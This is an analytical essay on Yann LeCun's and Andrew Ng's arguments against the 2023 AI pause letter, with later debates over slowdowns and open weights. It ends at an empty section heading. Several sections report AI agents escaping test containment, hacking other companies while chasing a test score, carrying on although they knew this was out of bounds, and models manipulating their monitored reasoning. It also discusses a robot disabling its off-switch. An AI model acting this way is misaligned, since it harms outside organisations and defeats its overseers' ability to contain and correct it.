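# Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng and open-source developers against AI pauses

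## The 2023 pause letter and the livestream against it

An AI pause is a halt to training AI models above a stated level, either for a fixed time or until certain conditions are met. The idea became widely known in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI labs to halt their largest training runs for at least six months. Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, two of the best-known AI researchers, responded on 7 April with a livestream called "Why the 6-Month AI Pause Is a Bad Idea".

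LeCun was then chief AI scientist at Meta and a professor at New York University, and had won the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. He has since left Meta and founded a company, AMI Labs. In October 2026 he still had "zero concerns" about human extinction, Forlini (2026) reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. Ng founded DeepLearning.AI, which teaches machine learning online, and had earlier helped launch Google's deep learning group, Google Brain. Bill Gates and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt also publicly opposed the pause that week, according to ETCentric's *Mixed Reactions to ‘Pause’ on AI Models Larger than GPT-4* (2023).

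To train a model, developers run huge amounts of data through a program that adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs improve. Whoever has the weights can run the model. Compute means the computing work that training and running take, and the chips that do it. A closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, runs only on servers that its developer controls or authorises. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and modify. People often call such models open source, though strictly that term belongs to models that come with the freedoms and materials needed to study and rebuild them. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Developers without access to a closed model's weights may still use it to copy part of that model's ability.

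A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. A slowdown, unlike a pause, limits the speed of frontier development without stopping it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks.

### The letter

The letter is dated 22 March 2023 and made the news a week later, when Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories. They included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and, less predictably, Emad Mostaque, the head of Stability AI, which had published the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion. By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures.

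The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", which OpenAI had released that month, for at least six months. It said the pause should be "public and verifiable" and include all key actors, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange a pause quickly. It also called for labs and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. Any system that followed the protocols should be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt".

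The signatories stated explicitly that other AI development could continue. They described the pause as "a stepping back from the dangerous race" to build bigger and less predictable models, and they wanted research to concentrate on making existing systems more accurate, interpretable and trustworthy.

The signatories never defined "more powerful than GPT-4" or explained who would verify the pause or how. The closest they came to proposing a mechanism was a separate request for regulators who would track highly capable systems and large pools of compute. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), published on 31 March, filled in some of these gaps. The organisers wrote that training compute is a fair proxy for a model's power, so a pause could apply to training runs above some threshold, which only a very small pool of developers could reach. They also conceded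 that the governance they had in mind would take longer than six months. The pause was meant to get that work started, which is relevant to the complaint that six months is too short to achieve anything.

### The livestream

LeCun first responded in a tweet: "Nope. I did not sign this letter. I disagree with its premise." He later deleted it, according to IoT World Today's *Musk, Wozniak Support Pausing the Training of ‘Powerful’ AI*. DeepLearning.AI then announced a conversation between him and Ng. The notice, *Why the 6-month AI Pause is a Bad Idea* (2023), listed four questions: what premises lay behind the proposal, what problems it had, how it would affect AI businesses, and which worries about AI were worthwhile. VentureBeat reported that thousands of people watched on YouTube.

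The two were old friends and agreed on almost everything, so the event was more a joint statement than a debate. Ng laid out the proposal. LeCun replied that a delay in research and development reminded him of "a new wave of obscurantism", and Ng listed the uses in education and health care that a model better than GPT-4 would help. (VentureBeat attributed the list to LeCun, but it seems to be Ng's.) They then discussed the fear of a runaway AI, which both found far-fetched, and how distant human-level AI was. Ng raised the practical objection only after that: competing labs and countries would not slow down on request. Later the audience asked what would justify a pause, why a colleague as eminent as Yoshua Bengio had signed, and whether a few rich companies would end up owning the best models.

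The following week, Ng summarized the conversation in three points in The Batch, DeepLearning.AI's newsletter. *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism* (Ng, 2023) calls the letter's premises about AI's potential for harm "sensationalistic and unrealistic", which would make a pause unnecessary. Ng also argued that a pause was unworkable without government intervention, which he expected to be even worse for competition and innovation. Finally, he argued that a pause that took effect would delay valuable products and do little good, because he thought AGI was decades away.

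He added that bias, job displacement and concentration of power were real problems, and he complained that talk of speculative risks drew attention away from them.

### LeCun and Bengio

The question about Bengio was awkward because he and LeCun had shared the Turing Award and had known each other since the 1980s, when Bengio was a master's student and LeCun a postdoc. LeCun attributed his disagreement with Bengio, who founded the Mila institute in Montreal, mostly to politics. He said Bengio thought it intrinsically bad for companies to control a technology for profit, whereas he himself thought such companies needed controlling but saw nothing intrinsically wrong with them. Bengio also disliked AI research done in secret, and LeCun agreed with him about that.

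Bengio's own account overlaps with this but goes much further. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, he wrote that he signed the letter "to alert the public to the need to reduce the acceleration" of AI development, and that he probably would not have signed a year earlier. Since then, he wrote, machines had become able to pass for people in conversation, and ChatGPT had made commercial competition far fiercer, so companies might abandon their "good habits of transparency and open science". He worried about concentrated power in the hands of individuals and countries as well as companies, and about markets, which "need competition, not monopolies". He does not object to profit itself anywhere in the post.

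He was also less apocalyptic than the livestream might suggest. He wrote that the likely danger came from "humans with bad intentions or simply unaware of the consequences of their actions", and denied that the letter predicted an autonomous GPT-4 threatening humanity. He thought nobody could guarantee that harmful autonomous systems would not appear, but he kept his distance from long-termism, the view that gives great weight to the far future, because more distant risks are more uncertain. He did not expect the companies to comply, but he wrote that "even if the hope is slim", a public discussion was worth starting.

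LeCun and Bengio both objected to secrecy but drew opposite conclusions from it. LeCun told the audience that OpenAI's lead would not last, because most of its ideas came from published work and rivals would soon match its products. He expected competition to make the field open again. Bengio thought competition was making the field more closed because it gave the least cautious company an advantage, and he wanted regulation to remove that advantage.

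### Regulating products and leaving research alone

LeCun and Ng supported some regulation of AI. "I'm all for regulating products that get in the hands of people," LeCun said in a remark that VentureBeat also quoted, but "I don't see the point of regulating research and development." He thought limits on research would only reduce the knowledge people need to make AI safer. He thought governments should regulate AI as they do drugs, aircraft and cars, by intervening when products endanger the public. Early cars had bad brakes and no seat belts, and the roads had no traffic signals. People added these safety measures step by step, and aviation developed similarly before an agency took charge of checking that its products were safe.

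Ng proposed more safety research, transparency, auditing, and public money for basic research through bodies such as the US National Science Foundation. He also wanted companies to release imperfect technology in small, contained steps. The signatories had requested much of this too, including auditing, certification, and robust public funding for technical safety research. The remaining disagreement is over the halt and how early a regulator may step in.

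LeCun was asked what would make a pause a good idea. He said a company should stop deploying a product if a small-scale trial reveals real harm, but even then he saw no case for banning AI research. He distinguished real harm from potential or imagined harm, and said real harm was very difficult to identify before it occurred.

LeCun's distinction between products and research weakens his case against the letter. Later in the same conversation, he said that GPT-4 was not research at all. He described OpenAI as having turned from a relatively open laboratory into a company that developed products, mostly for Microsoft, and revealed nothing about how they worked. But if training GPT-4 was product development, so was training its successors, which the signatories wanted to delay. The charge of obscurantism fits a delay to a handful of commercial training runs much less well than it fits a ban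 on AI research.

The signatories made roughly this reply. The Future of Life Institute wrote that its call did not imply a ban on all research and development or on systems already in use. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed, told the World Economic Forum's podcast that there was "a lot of misunderstanding about the letter", and that its purpose was to let regulation catch up. He described it as covering the release of stronger models as well as their development, which is a little broader than the text.

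LeCun could partly answer this objection by saying that a company learns things from a large training run, perhaps including things about safety, and that a halt would postpone that. As an example of the progress he had in mind, Ng said that models tuned to follow instructions were much less toxic than the raw language models before them. That seems right, but developers get this improvement by further training a model they already have, and the signatories had asked for more work of that kind on existing systems. Another defence would be that regulation should begin when a product reaches the public, whatever the earlier work is called. That position is coherent, but it is an argument about timing, and the value of free inquiry does little to support it.

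Drugs and aircraft are also poor examples of waiting for harm before regulating. A drug company must satisfy a regulator before it sells a medicine, and in most countries before it first gives one to a human volunteer. Aviation authorities certify an aircraft's design before it carries paying passengers. Bengio used the same industries, along with chemicals, to argue for accepting some slowdown. Russell pointed out that the police fine drivers for speeding without waiting for them to kill somebody, and said that a company whose system cannot meet the rules should not release it. But no drug regulator forbids all chemists from looking for stronger compounds while it drafts its rules. The comparison therefore supports licensing before release, which is stricter than LeCun's small trial followed by correction, but only weakly supports a general pause. LeCun has kept using it. In Seoul in October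 2026, he rejected calls for a slowdown and said that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building a jet, according to 박's *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (2026).

Ng allowed one exception to the rule about research. In 1975, at a conference in Asilomar, California, biologists agreed on containment measures for experiments with recombinant DNA, and the pause letter's organisers cited this as a precedent. Ng thought the biologists were right, because a pathogen can escape from a laboratory and no government can switch it off. He saw no realistic risk of AI escaping, and he noted that governments can make companies shut down their servers. That safeguard works for closed models but not for weights that thousands of people have already downloaded. Once Ng grants the exception, the rule depends on whether AI research can hurt outsiders before there is any product.

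In the summer of 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their testing environments and hacked other organisations (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations. Breaking into another company's systems is still much less serious than releasing a pathogen that nobody can recall. But the damage came before release, when a regulator who looks only at products has nothing to inspect.

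This problem has now arisen under European law. The EU's AI Act exempts research activities, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether it covers models that escape from testing. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disputed the Act's reach. In early December the European Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies to its requests for information. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that formal proceedings could open that month or in January, and that the incidents might count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

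LeCun could reply that a test is a kind of small-scale trial, so his answer already covers these cases, and the companies should correct the harm that appeared. Ordinary laws against computer intrusion may also apply. Neither reply would let a regulator intervene before a break-in. A rule requiring companies to contain models during testing would, and it would let training continue, but it would regulate how companies conduct research and development, which LeCun said he saw no point in regulating.

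## The claims that a halt is unnecessary and harmful

LeCun and Ng gave five reasons for thinking a halt unnecessary:

1. Human-level AI is decades away.
2. Nobody can make a machine safe before there is a design for it.
3. People able to build a superintelligence will also be able to give it good objectives.
4. AI has no drive to dominate.
5. AI will not escape from its developers in the way a pathogen can escape from a laboratory.

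The timeline matters most, because if AGI is fifty years away, the other questions can wait. But someone who expects AGI soon could still oppose a halt if they think such systems will be easy to control.

### How far off human-level AI is

Both men expected AGI eventually. LeCun had no doubt that machines would match or surpass people in every domain within a few decades. Ng spoke of another 30 to 50 years of progress, and asked what good a six-month pause would do on a fifty-year journey. Six months is 1% of fifty years but 10% of five years, so Ng's argument works only for people who accept his forecast.

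To support the forecast, LeCun said that a person reading eight hours a day would need 22,000 years to get through the roughly one trillion words then used to train a language model. The figure is sound, since it implies an ordinary reading speed of about 260 words a minute. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, and LeCun concluded that the machines' intelligence was not of the human kind. The comparison is good evidence that models learn much less from each word than people do. It is little evidence of what models can eventually do, because developers run thousands of chips in parallel and finish the training in months.

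He also said that if AI were close to human level, there would be robots that could clear a dinner table and fill the dishwasher, and level-five self-driving cars, which can drive anywhere a person can with nobody ready to take over. He made similar comparisons in Seoul in October 2026, saying that no robot could do what a 10-year-old can and that level-five cars did not exist, according to Nam (2026), in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*.

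He is still right on both counts, but less clearly than in 2023. Waymo runs a paid driverless taxi service in several US cities, though its cars drive only in certain places. It reports from its own studies that they are in fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Carmakers have tried out humanoid robots in their factories, but a factory is much tidier than a kitchen.

The yardsticks may be the wrong ones anyway. On the livestream, LeCun himself cited Moravec's paradox, that things that look intellectually demanding, such as chess, turn out to be easy for machines, while things any child can do turn out to be hard. If that is so, loading a dishwasher is one of the last things AI will learn, and a poor warning sign. As The Batch's *Halloween 2026* (2026) recounts, OpenAI's agents solved the million-dollar Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations of fluid motion can break down, in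 September 2026. No robot could yet reliably clean up after a meal. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues more generally that AI can become very useful or very dangerous by surpassing people at enough things, without matching them at everything.

LeCun now concedes some of this. He told his Seoul audience that today's AI reproduces knowledge people already have, except in mathematics and software development, 박 reports. That is a big exception, because AI research is largely mathematics and software. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is getting better at building the next generation of AI. Pachocki expects, based on OpenAI's internal results, that progress could continue at its recent speed until AI largely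 drives its own development. Amodei and Pachocki are describing their own companies, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust.

People still do much of the work. Fortune (2026) reported that at OpenAI, more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and that researchers seldom handed over high-level planning. AGI in the sense used here has not arrived and could still be a few decades away. But a fifty-year forecast will now hold only if the recent acceleration stalls, and LeCun and Ng's first premise is much weaker than in 2023.

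### Seatbelts for a car that does not exist

LeCun thought detailed discussion of how to make human-level AI safe was premature until somebody had a blueprint with at least a chance of working. He asked how anyone could design seatbelts for a car before the car exists, or a safe jet engine before the aeroplane.

He has since found unlikely support from Amodei, who wants AI companies to slow down now but thinks that pausing in 2023 "made little sense back then". Amodei argues that the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. Studying their alignment, meaning how to get AI to act as people intend, would in his view have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

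The 2023 signatories could reasonably reply that they had asked for auditors, shared protocols and regulators as well as technical research, and that such institutions take years to set up whatever form the technology eventually takes. The history of the car is also less reassuring than LeCun implies, since many drivers died before manufacturers fitted seatbelts as standard. Society could learn from those crashes because each one was small, but the fear about advanced AI is that one of the early accidents might be large.

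Even so, LeCun seems to have had the better of this argument in 2023, at least about technical work. But his premise no longer holds once AI systems are in use, and his own comparison with seatbelts implies that safety work should happen then. Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how AI goes wrong, and thinks an extra year or two spent studying them could greatly reduce the risk.

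LeCun can answer that he doesn't expect language models alone to reach human-level AI. He expects it to need something like the world models his company is building, which are meant to predict what will happen in the physical world after a given action. He said in Seoul that a system that acts has to be able to predict the consequences of its actions, or its makers cannot ensure that it behaves safely. If he is right that language models lack this ability, nobody can be sure that the agents companies already use will behave safely. He offers this as a reason to change the technology, but it could also be a reason to deploy the existing kind more slowly.

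### Good objectives and the drive to dominate

On the livestream, LeCun thought it very unlikely that people would be "smart enough to build those systems to be super intelligent" but not smart enough to design good objectives for them. This would be persuasive if engineers built AI as they build bridges, but Pachocki answers that AI is "grown more than designed". Developers repeat a simple optimisation step on an enormous amount of compute and get a system whose overall behaviour they cannot fully describe. They reward behaviour they like in training and hope that the model generalises from it as a person would. Developers can therefore be good at growing such a system without being good at predicting what it will do in a new situation.

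Pachocki also says that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, which fits LeCun's expectation that control would improve along with capability. He doubts that alignment will stay ahead, though, and OpenAI's main way of checking it is getting less reliable. The company monitors the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, but newer models are better at manipulating that reasoning and can do more without writing anything down. Pachocki, the chief scientist of a leading lab, says that no lab has solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. That makes it hard to keep assuming that the people who build these systems will simply get the objectives right.

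LeCun's argument about domination comes from *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 article he wrote with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. He argued that people want to dominate one another because they belong to a social species, and that solitary animals have no such motive. He said AI won't have it either unless somebody puts it there.

Most people worried about AI would accept that. Their argument, which Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom developed well before 2023, is that a system with almost any goal has reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, because both help it reach the goal. Stuart Russell put this to LeCun in an online exchange after the article appeared, using the example of a robot whose only aim is to fetch coffee. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for delivering the coffee and 0 otherwise, and somebody will switch it off on the way with probability *p*. Its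 expected reward is 1 − *p* if it leaves the switch alone and 1 if it can disable the switch first. So a robot that maximises expected reward will disable the switch whenever *p* is above zero, even if it has no wish for power.

LeCun replied that only a very incompetent designer would leave out safeguards. In the example, the designer could subtract a penalty *c* for tampering with the switch. The robot then gets 1 − *c* if it tampers and 1 − *p* if it does not, so it tampers only when *p* is greater than *c*. A large enough penalty solves the problem, but only if the designer thinks of the switch and everything else that would serve the robot equally well, and training instils the penalty as the designer meant it. LeCun is probably right that AI will have no inborn urge to dominate, but whether that makes it safe depends on his premise about objectives, which is shakier.

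### Escape and the Hugging Face incident

Ng's argument about escape was the most confidently stated of the five. He said that for an AI to escape, developers would first have to reach AGI, and the AGI would then have to outsmart billions of people who did not want it to hurt them. He thought this was implausible for decades, and maybe centuries.

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had left a locked test environment, reached the open internet and broken into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Ng's premise was wrong as he stated it, although the agents were not AGI and had to get past one company's containment, which is much easier than outsmarting billions of people.

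His comparison with pathogens is more convincing. Amodei grants that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. That would be far more like a pathogen, although it is a forecast.

LeCun has "zero concerns" about the incidents, Forlini reports. He blames poor oversight and design, calling the test environments "leaky and horribly designed" and the incidents "totally preventable". He also says many labs lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity. There is good evidence for this. OpenAI said its monitors, which read a model's reasoning, would have given over a day's warning of the breach, but it was not running them on these tests, The Batch reports. Mistakes in setting up test environments also let models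 from Google and Meta reach the internet.

LeCun goes too far, however, in saying that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". Nobody asked them to attack Hugging Face. According to The Batch, they recognised that the intrusion was unethical and out of bounds but carried on, and some risked failing their own tasks to help the group. Pachocki writes that they respected a rule against manipulating people but in other ways acted against the spirit of what OpenAI had taught them in other settings. OpenAI attributed the behaviour partly to training that had rewarded cheating. LeCun may mean only that the agents pursued the score they had been given. In that case, the agents he describes are similar to Russell's coffee robot, because they used other people's computers as a means to a harmless end.

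His diagnosis is also hard to reconcile with his premise about objectives. In 2023 he trusted that people who could build very capable systems could also make them behave. He now says that many of the labs building the most capable systems do not understand cybersecurity, which is an older and better understood field than alignment. Even an entirely preventable accident can be likely if the people in charge keep failing to prevent it.

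None of this shows that a general halt was the right response. Axios, citing Altman, reports that OpenAI paused its own model training after the breach. Anthropic cut all its internal tests off from the live internet until it can rely on its monitoring, and OpenAI says it has done the same for its riskier research environments. Those measures are much narrower than a general halt and deal directly with what went wrong.

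### What a halt would cost

Ng's main complaint was that a pause would delay valuable products, especially in education and health care. The loss in 2023 would have been smaller than this suggests, because schools and hospitals could have kept using GPT-4 and would have missed only what better models added during those six months. The loss from a halt today could be much larger. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and writes that his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later. If he is right about the cures, a great many people would die because of a year's delay. He wants to slow down anyway, so he and Ng disagree mainly about the danger rather than the benefits.

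This complaint is in some tension with Ng's fifty-year journey, since he thought six months was too short to make anyone safer but long enough to do a lot of harm. He can hold both views if the benefits are near and the dangers are remote, but not if the same models bring both, as agents that can find flaws in software seem to do.

LeCun also worried that a halt would set back safety research, and this part of the case has held up best. Pachocki writes that progress on alignment has been "very intertwined with general AI progress". Monitoring a model's written reasoning, for example, became possible only once developers had built models that reason in writing. The strongest argument he sees for training much smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against other AI, but he does not think this justifies racing. Researchers would still have plenty to learn from existing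 models during a short halt, so LeCun's worry is a stronger objection to a halt of several years.

LeCun also cited the Ottoman Empire, which he said became an intellectual backwater after stopping the printing press for fear that people would stray from religious orthodoxy. But Jewish printers were at work in Istanbul by the early sixteenth century, and Armenian and Greek printers followed them. The sultan did not authorise printing in Ottoman Turkish, which used Arabic letters, until 1727, nearly three centuries after Gutenberg. Kathryn Schwartz, in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (2017), found little evidence for the outright ban that European writers described. Metin Coşgel, Thomas Miceli and Jared Rubin come closer to LeCun's view in *The Political Economy of Mass Printing* (2012), where they argue that the sultans held printing back because it threatened the religious authorities who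 gave them legitimacy.

Even on that account, the example is a warning against restrictions that protect a ruler and last for centuries, and it has little bearing on a six-month pause. LeCun acknowledged that the press also contributed to a couple of hundred years of religious war in Europe, and he thought the Enlightenment was worth it. Perhaps it was, but someone who knew of both outcomes in advance might reasonably have wanted the press to spread a little more slowly.

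### The 2026 calls to slow down

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories wanted the means to slow down if necessary, not an immediate slowdown. The statement had 1,324 signatures by 2 August, including those of Pachocki and Amodei, according to Willison (2026) in *Open letters about AI development*.

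Both men went further in September. Pachocki wrote on 6 September that he expected and hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. Amodei then proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. He immediately committed Anthropic to the first step. Musk, who had signed the 2023 letter, agreed with Amodei within hours. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Altman did too, and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators.

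This was a remarkable change among people who had spent three years competing with one another, but it did not revive the 2023 proposal. Amodei says that pacing does not mean halting training. LeCun and Ng could fairly point out that even the companies now most worried about AI are asking for something milder than the pause the two men opposed.

LeCun rejected the slowdown too. He told Forlini that Amodei was "completely deluded" and that many people in AI safety had an agenda, meaning effective altruism, a philanthropic movement much concerned with risks from AI. These remarks don't address whether Amodei is right, but LeCun gave more substantial arguments in Seoul. He said that AI taking over the world was science fiction, that present systems were not smart enough to control humanity, and that AI advances gradually in many fields, so no superhuman system could suddenly appear and take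 charge. He added that developers could fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers.

Amodei thinks capabilities are growing faster than developers can test and secure them, which can happen without any sudden jump. The point about gradual progress doesn't address that concern, though it would be a good reply to somebody who feared that a machine would become all-powerful overnight. Fine-tuning does little to address the July incident, in which the agents' actions caused the damage. Pachocki, whose company relies on such training, describes it as very effective in the average case but sometimes brittle in situations that training did not cover.

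Other senior researchers share LeCun's impatience. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning now at the French research institute Inria, told Cerf (2026) that superintelligence is a science-fiction term (*Michael I. Jordan on AI*). He did not object to people discussing it as such, but thought its dominance in discussions of AI was very harmful to the technology's development and to young people.

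In his opening letter for the Halloween issue of The Batch, published at the end of October, Ng called fear-mongering an old tactic for gaining publicity and influencing politicians, and said that AI's power left the field with real problems to solve. He did not reply to Amodei in that issue, but an unsigned article in it recommended better software engineering and safety practices "rather than a pause in AI development", especially for models still in testing. Amodei had not asked for a pause. His first step, having outside evaluators check how companies train and test their models, is one way to find out whether companies follow such practices.

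## Meta's open releases and the case for open weights

Six weeks before the livestream, LeCun's employer, Meta, released a language model called LLaMA, and its weights leaked online within days. Meta later chose to publish the weights of stronger models, and LeCun became one of the best-known defenders of doing so. Someone can support both open weights and a pause, since a company could publish its existing models and stop training bigger ones. But many people have opposed both pauses and limits on publishing, for overlapping reasons. They think restrictions protect the leading companies and that AI gets safer when more people can work on it.

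### From Llama to Muse

Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), dated 24 February, offered the model to researchers who lacked the infrastructure to study large ones. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that Meta granted access case by case, under a noncommercial licence meant to prevent misuse. Within a week somebody had posted the weights on the message board 4chan through the file-sharing system BitTorrent, according to iiab.live's *LLaMA*. Vetting applicants then offered very little protection, because people could get the weights without Meta's approval.

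Meta released Llama 2 that July and let anyone download it and use it commercially, with some exceptions. A company with more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission, and nobody could use the model's output to improve a competing language model. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, objected that Llama 2 was not open source because Meta restricted its use, according to Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’ He’s Pushing*. The objection is right under that definition, because an open-source licence may not discriminate between users or purposes. The restrictions make little difference to the risk of misuse, since criminals ignore licences. But they do weaken the claim that open models take power from big companies, because Meta was deciding which competitors could build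 on its work.

In July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay, "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward". He argued that open source would spread the benefits of AI and prevent power from concentrating in a few companies, and said Meta's models had to be open "generation after generation". He was more guarded a year later, writing in a letter about superintelligence (AI that surpasses people across all domains) that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune, 2025).

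By then Llama was in trouble. Critics had alleged that Llama 4's training data contained benchmark answers, and Meta reorganised its AI work, according to *Life After Llama*, an article in The Batch. LeCun left for AMI Labs at the end of 2025. In April 2026, Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its new Meta Superintelligence Labs, as a closed model, although Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would include open models too (Ars Technica, *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark*, 2026).

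He kept the promise within months. On 10 August Meta published Muse Glimmer's 30 billion parameters, or weights. Hugging Face (2026) described the model as a distilled version of Muse under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets anyone use it for any purpose. In *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, Willison (2026) welcomed the licence as an improvement on "the janky Llama licenses of old". Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) followed on 15 October. Muse Spark Open is Muse Spark 1.2 under another name, as the title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms. It has 816 billion parameters and runs on two Apple desktop computers with a terabyte of memory between them.

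Meta has published the weights of a small Muse model and a very large one. The large model has its own licence, with "limited commercial terms" that let many developers, but not all, use it free. The old objection to Llama 2 therefore applies again.

### What Meta gains

LeCun gave the business case in a 2024 interview with Lex Fridman (Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). Meta earns its money from advertising and from businesses that want to reach its users. A pizza shop, for instance, might pay for a model that takes orders over WhatsApp. Meta has to build the model for those customers anyway, so LeCun thought the company lost nothing by also giving it away. Outsiders would suggest improvements, as thousands had with Llama 2, and if somebody built a useful application, Meta could buy it.

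Meta also had self-interested reasons to release its models openly. Doubters argued that it had come late to AI and wanted to open up the competition with a powerful free model, according to The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist* (2024). A good free model limits what OpenAI or Anthropic can charge for a similar one, and hurts Meta much less. Zuckerberg also resented having to build his apps on Apple's phones under Apple's rules, and did not want to depend on another company's platform again. These motives are compatible with a sincere belief in openness, but they mean that Meta's generosity depended on its position in the market.

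That position had changed by 2026. Meta was selling access to Muse Spark 1.1, and Zuckerberg called his rivals' prices "very extreme". *Meta Sparks A Price War* identifies Meta's ability to subsidise its models with advertising revenue as an advantage over labs that rely on subscriptions and access fees. Cheap access puts pressure on those labs much as free weights do. But once Meta charges for its models, it can lose revenue when another company hosts them for less, which probably explains the commercial limits in the new licence.

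In his 10 August 2026 essay for Meta, *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg calls even a two-month advantage "incredibly valuable". That gives him a good reason to keep his newest models closed for a while, and he promises to release only "some" open models.

### Concentrated power

LeCun told Fridman that he saw the concentration of power through proprietary AI as "a much bigger danger than everything else". He expected people to use AI assistants for nearly everything they do in the digital world. He argued that no assistant can seem unbiased to everyone, so people need a choice of assistants for the same reason that a democracy needs a free and varied press. He doubted that the French government would let three companies on the American west coast control what its citizens read. He also described a project to make Llama 2 work in all 22 of India's official languages, and another to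 give people in Senegal, which has few doctors, medical information in their own languages.

These benefits are real, and a closed model's owner might never have bothered to provide them. But LeCun acknowledged that only a few companies could train the underlying models, so everyone else's choice of assistant depends on one of those companies continuing to publish. Muse Spark's closed release worried developers who had built projects on Llama. They could keep the models they had downloaded, but they had no right to the next one.

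LeCun's point has a gap as an argument against a pause. The 2023 letter would have stopped only training beyond GPT-4, and no open model was that strong at the time. Open developers could have kept working while OpenAI paused, and OpenAI's lead would have shrunk. The worry about power applies better to measures that might accompany or follow a pause, such as licences that only rich companies can afford, or an authority that controls everybody's large computers.

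Zuckerberg goes further, arguing that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win in court even when wrong, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is now. He thinks the same holds for business and cybersecurity, and that many competing agents would keep one another in check. On this view, the most dangerous course is for leading labs to train powerful models and keep them to themselves.

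He raises the weak point in this argument himself. An AI that improves itself, he writes, might get 100 times as much intelligence from each gigawatt of power, and so outweigh everyone else combined while using a fraction of the world's compute. He answers that Meta, the other frontier labs and the cloud companies should build enough compute to stay competitive in self-improvement while giving most of it to people's own goals. But publishing weights doesn't make the companies keep to that plan. A few very large companies would still hold the balance of power, and the public would have to trust them with it.

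He is also less opposed to delay than he first appears. He warns that slowing American releases by even a month could put American leadership at risk, but accepts that if American labs get more than a few months ahead, taking longer to deal with new risks "may lead to safer solutions". The essay did not persuade Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute. He told Fortune (2026) that Meta had chosen a path of "human replacement and disempowerment", and called on governments to arrange a pause on advanced AI.

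### Many eyes

Supporters of open weights also argue that more flaws will be found if more people can examine a model. In October 2023 Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, published a joint statement on AI safety and openness, which LeCun and Ng both signed. The signatories accepted that people could abuse open models, but pointed out that they could abuse closed ones too. They argued that public access and scrutiny had generally made technology safer. This argument drew on the example of open-source software, where anyone can read the code and report a mistake.

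Weights are much harder to read than code. A programmer can see what is wrong with a faulty line, but nobody can find a dangerous behaviour by looking through 816 billion numbers. Researchers with the weights can still do a lot that ordinary customers of a closed model can't, such as tracing what happens inside the model or testing how easily further training removes its safeguards. This is a good reason to publish models for research.

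Zuckerberg relies on a comparison with open-source software when he writes that open systems are easy to upgrade, but the comparison fails for repairs. When volunteers fix a security hole in an open-source program, users install the update because they want the hole closed, but when a developer fixes a model, the old copies still work, and anyone who wants the dangerous version will keep it.

### The July 2026 letter

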